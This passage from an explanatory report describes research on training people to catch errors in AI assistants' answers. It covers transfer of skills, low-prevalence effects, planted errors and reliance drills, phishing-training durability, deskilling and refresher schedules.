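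The puzzle is a hard test because a fortress and a tumour have nothing obvious in common. Catrambone and Holyoak cite other research in which people used an earlier solution unprompted several days later, when the two problems shared at least one striking surface feature. Two answers from the same chatbot look much more alike than a fortress and a tumour, so near transfer should be easier. For far transfer, a trainer could use the comparison exercise. Trainees might compare a wrong tenancy deadline, a wrong length of service and a wrong hotel booking, and write down the mistake behind all three, which is miscounting the first or last day or year.

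Teaching an abstract rule with examples can carry over to new problems better than teaching with stories alone. Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught students the law of large numbers, which says that large samples give more reliable estimates than small ones. Students who learned the rule in one subject area could use it in another, but the benefit faded unless the new problem's subject reminded them of the lesson. In their reply, *Statistical Reasoning*, Ploger and Wilson (1991) accepted that the training had improved performance but pointed out that most of the students still did not apply the rule afterwards. Both findings can be true because a minority who use the rule can raise the group's average. An employer should therefore find out how many trained people use a check, as well as whether the average score has risen.

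Some rules of this kind would apply to an AI's answers on almost any topic. Trattner lists four ways in which claims go beyond their evidence: treating an association as a cause, extending a finding to people nobody studied, mistaking a substitute measure for the outcome that matters, and assuming that an effect holds at other doses, durations or settings. For example, someone might learn that a trial of a sports drink in trained athletes shows little about people who rarely exercise. They could then apply the same rule to a claim that a reading app works for adults when its only trial involved children.

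Trattner suggests that trainees practise the rule by working out which change to the study would alter the right conclusion, which they can't do by copying the AI's verdict. But they would still have to recognise, without being told, which rule applies to a new claim. Trattner treats this as a separate problem from remembering the rule, and has not yet tested whether people can do it on new topics.

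### What a trained user can take to a new model

Clues to one model's mistakes go out of date when the model changes, as happened between successive versions of GPT. Relying on an outdated clue wastes time and can give false reassurance. In the housing office's sample, the assistant got 24 of 60 deadline answers wrong. Suppose its replacement gets only 3 of 60 deadline answers wrong, but 15 of 60 answers about who pays for repairs. Staff who still check every deadline and nothing else will do as much work as before, find 3 errors instead of 24, and miss all 15 repair errors.

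Methods of checking should last longer, because they compare the answer with something outside the model. Counting the days on a calendar will expose a miscount by any assistant, but no other kind of mistake. If the new assistant counts correctly from the wrong notice period, its date will match the calendar count but still be wrong, and only someone who knows the tenancy rules or looks them up will catch the error. Subject knowledge takes the longest to teach, but it doesn't depend on the model.

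None of the training experiments described so far was designed to compare how well people judge the model they practised on with how well they judge a new one, so this ranking is a reasonable guess. An office that changes models can rely less on that guess by having an expert check a sample of the new model's answers and revise the list of weak spots, and by giving staff a new test on that model's answers.

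### Programmers who missed a coding agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, provides some evidence on which kinds of knowledge help with an unfamiliar AI tool. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and contained a silent defect, meaning a mistake that the checks didn't reveal, in the last two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

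People found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures that had a rating. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks.

Much of this extra checking could not have revealed the mistake. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Across all the silent defects, people stuck to general checks in 23 cases and looked into a specific risk in 40. In 35 of those 40 cases they produced evidence of the defect, but in five of the 35 they did not see what it meant.

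The participants did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were better at recognising the defect in the second. Suspicion alone would not have been enough to fix a defect, so this looks like near transfer of a real skill to new tasks with the same agent. Every participant saw their results, so practice may explain as much of the improvement as the feedback does. One participant also reported suspecting a trap after failing a task, which people are less likely to do at work. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second).

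Knowledge of programming seems to have helped more than experience with AI. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits the idea that subject knowledge carries over to a new tool better than familiarity with AI does.

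Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because only six people faced that second sequence.

### How rarity changes the value of a rejection

Even if a skill carries over perfectly, it is less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a trained user catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, whatever the error rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

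| | 20% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 200 | 20 |
| **Wrong answers rejected** | 120 | 12 |
| **Right answers rejected** | 80 | 98 |
| **Share of rejections that are justified** | 60% | 11% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 80 | 8 |

The user's d-prime is 1.53 in both columns, but when 2% of answers are wrong, about nine in ten rejections are mistakes because there are so many more right answers to reject. To get back to 60% justified rejections with the same d-prime, the user would have to accept almost every answer and would catch only about 4% of the errors.

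Checking a suspicious answer is therefore usually better than rejecting it, but checking also saves less time when errors are rarer. In the earlier example, a check took 5 minutes and a missed error wasted 30. At a 20% error rate, checking the 200 suspicious answers takes 1,000 minutes and saves 3,600. At 2%, checking 110 answers takes 550 minutes and saves only 360 minutes. Checking becomes worthwhile again if a missed error wastes more than about 46 minutes, as a wrong eviction date would.

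### Why people miss rare targets

The user's behaviour will probably change as errors become rarer, although the example so far assumes that it stays the same. People searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed a far larger share of guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when half did. This was mainly because their criterion changed, meaning that they needed stronger evidence before they reported a weapon.

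Other experiments had found the opposite. When blue dots became rare among purple ones, people started to call more of the in-between dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. The share then fell to 10% for the next 400, without announcement. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without it. The main analysis covered 51 people.

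After the change, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue, as in the baggage search, while people who got none called more dots blue. In both cases d-prime stayed largely the same, so only the threshold had moved. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that when targets become rare, people who get feedback become more reluctant to report one, because most of the mistakes they hear about are false alarms. In this account, people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", so they may think they have become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases.

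For someone checking an AI, the targets are wrong answers, so feedback on an assistant that seldom errs should make people more willing to accept doubtful answers. Jones and colleagues found something similar. In their study, people who had received feedback on a model with a perfect record mostly missed its first error. It is less clear that people without feedback would grow more suspicious. Lyu and colleagues mention that fingerprint examiners missed more targets when targets were rare if they had feedback, but that their threshold didn't shift without it. Chatbot users also don't have to give a verdict on every answer, as the people judging dots did. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, Naito (2026) argues that reviewers simply check less as errors become rare.

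Becoming less suspicious as errors get rarer is sometimes reasonable. Under Peh and colleagues' rule, if the error rate falls from 20% to 2% and the stakes stay the same, people should require about 12 times stronger evidence before rejecting an answer. The shift does harm when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, as in screening suitcases for bombs.

The order of the tasks also mattered, because people who did the task with feedback first tended to keep their stricter threshold after the feedback stopped. In the experiment with shapes, they showed no sign of becoming more willing to report targets. A threshold learned in training may therefore carry over into work, at least for a while. The housing office's practice session ended at the real error rate so that staff wouldn't reject too many right answers. Where a missed error would be disastrous, the trainer might prefer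 to end with a set in which half the answers are wrong. Lyu and colleagues mention such practice before a search for rare targets as a possible remedy, but it would work only if the effect lasted.

### Planted errors at airports

Another remedy is to add errors on purpose so that they are less rare. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principles of this method to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

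Airports typically add fake threats to the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When security officers report a threat, the system immediately tells them whether it was fake. If it was, they look at the image again with the fake threat removed, in case there is also a real one. If it wasn't, they or their colleagues inspect the bag further. European Union rules require more training for officers who detect too few of the fake threats.

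Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who detected more planted threats were also better at catching people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. Detection of planted images is therefore a useful measure of performance, but this comparison can't show whether seeing the images also improves performance.

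An officer needed to see about 100 planted images before the score was reliable enough for a rough assessment (a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean no random error). Testing experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person. By the standard formula for test length, which fitted the airport's data, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. An office worker who handles 50 AI answers a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would need 67 working days to see 100 planted errors.

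The measure also leaves out false alarms, because this type of system counts only how many planted threats an officer finds. Some systems instead show stored images of whole bags, with and without threats, and can measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

People may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that about one planted image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Officers had said they sometimes spotted a threat because it looked artificial. In a test with 83 officers and 600 images, threats that lined up oddly with the objects around them were easier to find, but the effect on overall results was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without such images the airport's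 miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Planted errors in AI answers could have the same weakness. If someone adds a false sentence to a chatbot's reply, a change of style might give it away, and staff would learn to look for clumsy editing instead of false statements. An organisation could guard against this by using real mistakes its assistant has made, provided the assistant still runs on the same model.

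Lyu and colleagues also discuss having the system falsely tell people that they have missed targets. In one experiment, this led people to find more real targets but also raise more false alarms. People would presumably stop believing the feedback once they found out it was false.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors to test people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI's advice worse to see whether people follow it on a problem they would have solved better alone. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. Its main example is a doctor who uses an AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

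1. The organisation decides what kind of mistake to introduce. It has to matter without being too obvious, such as a small medical inaccuracy that could harm a patient.
2. It assesses the risk. The email system could block all outgoing messages during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply.
3. It runs the drill, for example in one email out of every thousand. A doctor who tries to send the false information fails.
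4. It makes sure that nobody has come to harm, and explains the drill to the doctor afterwards.
5. It responds to failures, at first with a simple warning and then, if they continue, with a course. If many people fail, it may need to change how they work with the AI or, in extreme cases, remove it.

Some settings are too dangerous for secret drills. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command, where nobody should ever let an AI mislead its operator. Drills there would have to run in a separate training system, which would make them less realistic.

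Drills can do harm even when nobody acts on the false advice. Employees may become anxious if they feel someone could trick them at any moment. They may start to reject good advice, or avoid the drills by using other AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues hope that a conversation after each drill will limit these problems.

One drill per thousand emails is also too few to judge individuals. A doctor who answers 50 emails a day would get about one drill a month and need more than eight years to reach the 100 planted cases that gave a rough score at the airport. Someone who catches 60% of errors will fail any single drill 40% of the time, so one failure is little evidence of poor skill. The results are more useful for a whole organisation. If 200 doctors each get one drill a month, their combined catch rate will be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

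Such rare drills are also unlikely to keep people alert. There was a hint in the coding study that a single correct result is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure. If so, a doctor will have relaxed long before the next drill. More frequent drills might help, but they would bring more interruptions and risk.

Hunter and colleagues proposed a trial of reliance drills but did not report one. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour, either without AI, with AI advice, or with AI advice and one or two drills followed by feedback. The researchers would count how often AI advice led students to wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided, and compare overall scores to check whether the drills made students reject too much good advice. An optional fourth group would see the drills' planted errors but get no feedback, which would help separate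 the effect of the feedback from that of the errors themselves.

The trial would be a sensible start, but it would last only an hour, and the students would be expecting a test. A workplace trial should also count how many right answers people reject, because the proposed drill leaves this out, as the airport scores do.

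## How long the gains last

Most of the experiments that trained people on AI answers took place in a single session. The longest stated gap between training and test was two days, in the French school workshop. None of the experiments described so far tested trained people on AI errors weeks or months later, so any estimate of how long the gains last has to come from related skills, such as spotting misinformation or scam emails.

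People can lose a gain by forgetting what they learned, in which case they need to repeat the training. Even if they remember it, their threshold for rejecting an answer can drift back to its old level, and they then need a reminder of how often the AI is wrong. They can also get out of practice because the AI does the work for them, in which case they need to do some work without the AI.

A later test must include right answers as well as wrong ones to show whether people have forgotten how to spot errors or have just become less willing to flag answers. In a hypothetical example, the share of errors caught could fall from 70% to 50% for either reason.

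| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight after the course** | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |
| **Six months later, if the threshold has drifted** | 50% | 6% | 1.55 |
| **Six months later, if people have forgotten** | 50% | 15% | 1.04 |

A drifting threshold isn't always harmful. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, people whose threshold drifts as shown in the table catch two fewer errors but raise about eight fewer false alarms. People who forget what they learned also catch two fewer errors, but their false alarms don't fall.

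### Resistance to misinformation

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people for *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). They studied "inoculation", which means showing people weakened examples of misleading content and explaining the tricks behind it. Trained participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, played the *Bad News* game, or watched a short video about emotional manipulation. Some also had a refresher eight or nine days later. The table gives the trained participants' advantage over untrained people in standard deviations.

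| | Straight after | 8 to 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| **Game** | 0.78 | 0.24 (uncertain) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| **Video** | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Forgetting often follows this pattern, which is a reason to hold the first refresher early. But at 29 days, the group that read the text twice did not do reliably better than the group that read it once.

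The three tests measured different things. After the text, people estimated how much climate scientists agree, which is a single belief. After the game, they rated how reliable misleading posts were, so someone who had become suspicious of everything would have scored well. Only the video test asked people to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, so it comes closest to testing discrimination. The video's initial effect was small, but only about a fifth of it had gone after 29 days. That figure may understate the loss, because the first test covered 5,703 people and the later one only 2,220. Maertens and colleagues also think taking the first test helped people remember the lesson.

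The video experiment compared three refreshers. At 29 days, people who had watched a new video reviewing how to recognise emotional manipulation had an advantage of 0.44, more than the original video had given them at the start. The advantage was 0.26 for people who watched a video that only warned about the threat of misinformation and 0.25 for those who rewatched the original, both close to the 0.23 for people who had no refresher.

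Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effect lasts mainly because people remember the lesson, and that motivation matters less. The failure of the warning video fits this conclusion, but the result of repeating the original video fits less well. The repeat improved people's memory of the lesson at least as much as the new video did, yet it did little for their judgement. The new video may have helped for some other reason, such as showing the same idea in a new form.

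Other studies of misinformation have found similar timing. Trattner, citing a 2021 study by Maertens and colleagues among others, reports that the effects of corrections, media literacy and inoculation faded within weeks or months in every study that measured how long they lasted.

### Lessons on health claims that lasted a year

Longer courses have done better. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools to teach a course on judging health claims or to carry on as usual. Children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons over one term, with a comic-style textbook, exercises and class activities. They learned 12 ideas, including that one person's experience is a poor basis for a claim and that an expert's opinion alone is not enough.

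A year later, the trained children answered 68.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 53.0% for the untrained children. Guessing would have given 39%. Of the trained children, 80.1% passed, compared with 51.5% of the others. More than a third of the children in each group missed this test, and those who took it had answered the same questions a year before. But both problems affected the two groups about equally, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

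The gains from similar lessons for older pupils also lasted, with some fading. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 61.7% of trained pupils in Kenya passed straight after the course and 53.2% passed a year later. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5% of trained pupils in Rwanda passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of untrained pupils. Trattner cites a trial by Semakula and colleagues (2020) in which a podcast on the same kind of rules still helped people a year later.

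These courses differ from the misinformation experiments in several ways, so no single feature explains why their gains lasted. They took hours instead of minutes, spread the practice over a school term, and taught general rules with many examples. Pupils also knew from the tests that they were judging health claims. A chatbot user has to remember to apply a rule in the middle of other work, and many people in the fortress and tumour experiments failed to do that after half an hour.

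Most of the 12 ideas in the Ugandan course are reasons to doubt a claim. The overall test score doesn't measure whether the children were still willing to accept well-supported claims, so some of the lasting gain could come from their being more sceptical of claims in general.

Gains can also last in adults. The debiasing games still had an effect after 8 to 12 weeks. Trained forecasters kept their lead through a nine-month season, though they practised and saw their scores throughout.

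### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Like a wrong answer from a good AI system, a phishing email is rare among many good ones, and it arrives long after the training, when the reader is busy with something else. Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails, so there is far more workplace evidence on phishing than on AI errors.

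*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 409 employees at a German land survey office could tell phishing emails from genuine ones before and after a compulsory tutorial. The tutorial lasted three to four hours and covered passwords and general security as well as phishing. Employees did significantly better than before the tutorial both straight afterwards and four months later, but not six months later.

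The researchers then tried four refreshers. A video and a set of interactive examples worked best. Six months later, people who had used either still did better than before the tutorial. Text refreshers were less effective. The lack of a significant gain at six months doesn't prove that people had forgotten everything, since the study could have missed a small gain, but it suggests that employers shouldn't wait that long to offer a refresher.

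Tests with emails sent to real inboxes have been more discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Every employee had to take an online security course once a year. People who had taken it in the past month clicked on fake phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This could mean that any benefit disappeared within weeks, or that there never was one. The results don't show which, because the study had no group that never took the course.

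The same employees also took part in a randomised trial of "embedded" training, in which anyone who clicked on a fake phishing link was sent straight to a lesson. The control group saw only an error page. Training lowered the share who clicked by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of people clicked on a fake message about a password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy.

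Much of the problem was that people learned little in the first place. Over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, but Ho and colleagues warn that people who finish a lesson may have been more careful to begin with.

Embedded training may even do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months, and Ho and colleagues report that those who received embedded training clicked on fake emails more often than those who received none. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees over nearly four years. Of the people who clicked on one fake email and saw the lesson, 20% clicked on the next one,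 compared with 9% of the others.

Much of that gap comes from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people may become bolder when a click has no consequences. But everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the lesson's effect from the click's. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson clearly told people to report suspicious emails or explained how scammers exploit emotions and mental shortcuts.

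Employers who test staff by planting errors in AI answers should therefore not rely on a page of advice that appears after each missed error. Staff may close the page without reading it, and those who never miss an error will never see it. All staff should practise finding errors, and the lesson should end with something to do, such as opening the notice and counting the days.

### Wariness that wears off overnight

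A study of visual training suggests that a change in criterion can disappear much faster than a skill. *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently* (2012) used a Vernier task, in which people see two slightly misaligned lines and say which way one is shifted. Practice can improve people's ability to see the shift (their sensitivity, or d-prime). It can also make them more inclined to say "left" or "right" when they are unsure (a change in their criterion). Changes in criterion were gone the next day, but improvements in sensitivity remained. Feedback at the end of a block of trials improved sensitivity without changing the criterion.

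If judgements of AI answers work the same way, a course that only makes people warier could appear to work at first but lose its effect by the next day. The tests of the Estonian lesson and of Vicente and Matute's warnings came too soon to rule this out. A test the next day would be an easy way to find out.

However, the comparison may be too pessimistic. People judging lines had no reason to prefer "left" or "right" the next day. A housing officer who has learned that the assistant gets four in ten deadlines wrong has a good reason to stay wary of deadlines, and can do so for as long as they remember the figure. This wariness may last longer than the kind that follows a recent scare.

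A reminder can also restore wariness without teaching anything new. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a large phishing study in one company, attributes the benefit of embedded training to the periodic reminder of the threat. Employees rarely read the lessons. This seems to contradict the video experiment, where a warning without content did almost nothing. The results may differ because the phishing study counted how often people fell for fake emails, which greater caution alone can reduce, while the video test required people to tell good posts from bad ones. If so, a one-line reminder that the AI makes mistakes might restore the catch rate but not d-prime.

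### Losing practice because the AI does the work

People can also lose a skill because they stop using it. Trattner describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) on a related problem, in which using AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place. Secondary school pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than pupils who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

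There is some evidence that experienced doctors lost skill after AI was introduced. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

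The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial with a different design, found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

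| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but neither group was reliably better or worse after using it than before. But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%, which would be a drop of 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

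Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore fade once people stop using AI. That would not help an office that uses AI every day, because its staff are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

### A month of conversations with an AI fact-checker

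Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed the same people for four weeks. At the start of each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two AI-generated, and judged which were real. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, judged the same items again, and finally judged new items alone.

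The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But from the first session to the last, their accuracy on new items right after using it fell by 15.3 points. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7). People seem to have recovered much of their ability between sessions, so some of the larger drop may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot.

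Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. This suggests that people got worse at telling fake items from real ones, not just more trusting, since more trusting people would also have got more of the real items right. These estimates are rough because each person judged only four new items per session.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group doing the same task for a month without AI. Such a group might have declined as well, for example through boredom. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited supplied usable results, and the task was to recognise AI-made news, not AI errors. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, supports the more modest conclusion that people learned nothing from the chatbot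 that they could use alone, but didn't become worse either. Accuracy among its 80 participants rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it.

Participants' impressions of their progress were unreliable. In the month-long study, 18 of the 67 grew more confident that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, while the group as a whole did not improve. Guiding questions from the chatbot may have helped. People whose chatbot asked them tended to do better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but Rani and colleagues tested many correlations, and some would look meaningful by chance.

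### Trattner's theory of checking and memory

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, explains how a reliable assistant could leave people with less skill. It covers practice in which someone judges a claim with an assistant's help and then reads a correct explanation from another source. The theory has four steps, each affecting the next.

**Perceived reliability.** People start from what they have been told about the assistant and adjust it as they see whether its answers are right. The formula given earlier combines the initial estimate with these observations. If someone hears that an assistant is 90% reliable, gives that estimate the weight of ten answers and then sees 24 right answers, perceived reliability rises to (9 + 24) / (10 + 24), or 97%. If two of the 24 answers are wrong, it is 91%.

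People check an AI assistant's work less often when they think the assistant is more reliable and when checking takes more effort. They check more often when they trust their own ability. If the task can't be completed without a check, they always check, whatever they think of the assistant.

**Memory strength.** Each check adds to the person's memory of the rule it uses, even if the check goes wrong, because the explanation then corrects it. Reading the explanation without checking adds much less. Every addition fades with time. In a simplified version that ignores what the person knew beforehand, the strength of the memory is

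ln(sum of *w* × *t*^(−*d*))

where *w* is 1 for a check and a small fraction for an explanation read without one, *t* is the number of days since then, and *d* sets how fast the memory fades. In the full theory, practice fades faster when the memory is already strong, so several short sessions work better than one long one.

**Later judgement.** The stronger the memory, the more likely the person is to recognise that a new claim calls for the rule. The probability is

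1 / (1 + *e*^(−(strength − threshold) / noise))

Suppose two people each practise the same rule on eight claims. One checks all eight. The other checks two and, trusting the assistant, only reads the explanation for the remaining six. With *d* = 0.5, a check made 100 days ago counts for 0.1, and suppose reading an explanation counts for a tenth of that. The sums are 0.8 and 0.26, so the strengths are −0.22 and −1.35. If the threshold is −1 and the noise is 0.5, the first person has an 83% chance of recognising that a new claim calls for the rule, and the second has a 33% chance. These values are invented to illustrate how two people who gave the same answers during practice could differ three months later.

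Trattner simulated the theory with 1,000 sets of assumptions. Each simulated person practised on 24 claims in three weekly sessions, then took a test without the assistant 90 days later.

| Practice | Claims checked | Typical gain after 90 days (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant always right, and described as such** | 16% | Comparison |
| **Said to make errors, but never does** | 40% | 2.4 |
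| **Makes errors, as stated** | 57% | 3.6 |
| **Always right, but the task requires a check** | 100% | 5.8 |

The simulation is not evidence that people learn this way, because Trattner collected no data and the direction of the gains follows from the theory's assumptions. If people learn as much from reading an explanation as from checking, the gains disappear. Doubt might also make people check more thoroughly, in which case their reason for checking would matter too. Trattner estimates that a good test of this would need about 530 people in each group.

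Some real experiments fit the general idea. Trattner cites three by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation. When they decided first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right.

The theory doesn't cover ordinary use, where nobody explains afterwards what the right answer was. Its most useful implication for trainers is that they should set tasks people can't complete by copying the assistant. For example, the housing office could ask staff both whether the assistant's deadline is right and which day the notice period starts.

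### A refresher schedule

No trial has tested a refresher schedule for catching AI errors. The housing office could start with this schedule and adjust it based on its own results.

| When | What staff do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **The next day** | Judge 20 new answers, half of them wrong, with no reminder of the course | Shows what is left once any temporary wariness has worn off |
| **After about ten days** | Spend 15 minutes practising the checks on new examples | Forgetting is fastest at the start, and a refresher at nine days helped in the video experiment |
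| **Every four months** | Take a short test, then practise with interactive examples | The phishing tutorial still helped at four months but not clearly at six |
| **Every week** | Work out a few answers before looking at the assistant's | Keeps up the skills that the assistant would otherwise replace |
| **When the model changes** | Learn the new error rates and judge a sample of new answers | Old clues may no longer work |

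The German survey office chose to run refreshers every six months. An interval of four months is safer for a first attempt, because the benefit may have gone before six months. If staff do as well on a test at four months as they did the day after the course, the interval can be longer.

Each test should come before the practice, because a test given afterwards measures only what people have just learned. As in the practice session, the trainer should tell staff how many of the answers are wrong. If the catch rate has fallen but d-prime has not, staff may only need to hear the current error rate. If d-prime has fallen, they need to practise the checks again.

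The weekly exercise takes the most time over a year and has the least direct evidence behind it. The office could limit it to answers where a missed error would do the most harm, such as eviction dates.

To find out whether the ten-day refresher is worth the time, the office could give it to a random half of its staff and compare the two halves at the four-month test. It could also train a random half of the staff four months before the rest, then test everyone just before the second group starts, to see whether the training still helps people catch AI errors after four months.

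## Combining user training with changes to the AI

The housing office can train its staff to catch errors, change the assistant so that errors are rarer or easier to see, or do both. The benefit of doing both isn't simply the sum of the separate benefits. In this invented example, the assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and untrained staff catch 40% of the errors.

| | Wrong answers | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
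|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| **Training only** | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| **Better AI only** | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| **Better AI, but staff relax** | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| **Both, and the trained catch rate holds** | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| **Both, but they tackle the same errors** | 50 | 47% | 27 |

Halving the errors from 100 to 50 helps untrained staff even if they stop checking, because 50 errors would get through instead of 60. Trained staff let only 40 through before the AI improved, and they would still let 40 through if their catch rate fell from 60% to 20%. In general, if people catch a share *c* of the errors, halving the errors helps only if their new catch rate stays above 2*c* − 1. People who caught 80% would need to keep catching more than 60%. Since people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, the office should test staff again after every upgrade.

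The last row shows what happens when training and the better AI address the same mistakes. In the expert's sample, 60% of the assistant's errors concerned deadlines, so about 60 of these 100 errors would too. Suppose the course taught staff to catch 44 of those 60, but they still caught only 16 of the other 40, for a total of 60. The office then gives the assistant a date calculator, which removes 50 of the deadline errors. Trained staff will catch about 23 of the 50 errors that remain and miss 27, only 3 fewer than untrained staff would miss with the calculator. It makes more sense to fix the assistant first and then train people on the errors it still makes.

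The table leaves out right answers that staff reject. If training also raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%, staff would reject 180 of the 900 right answers instead of 90. With the better AI and no training, they would reject 95 of 950.

### Assistants that state how sure they are

An AI assistant could show a confidence level with each answer, so that staff know which answers to check first. Suppose it gives 200 answers at 70% confidence, of which 60 are wrong, and 800 at 95% confidence, of which 40 are wrong. If staff catch 40% of all errors, they miss 60. If they check every 70% answer and find all the errors there, while still catching 40% of the errors in the rest, they miss 24. If they check every 70% answer but stop looking for errors in the 95% answers, they miss 40.

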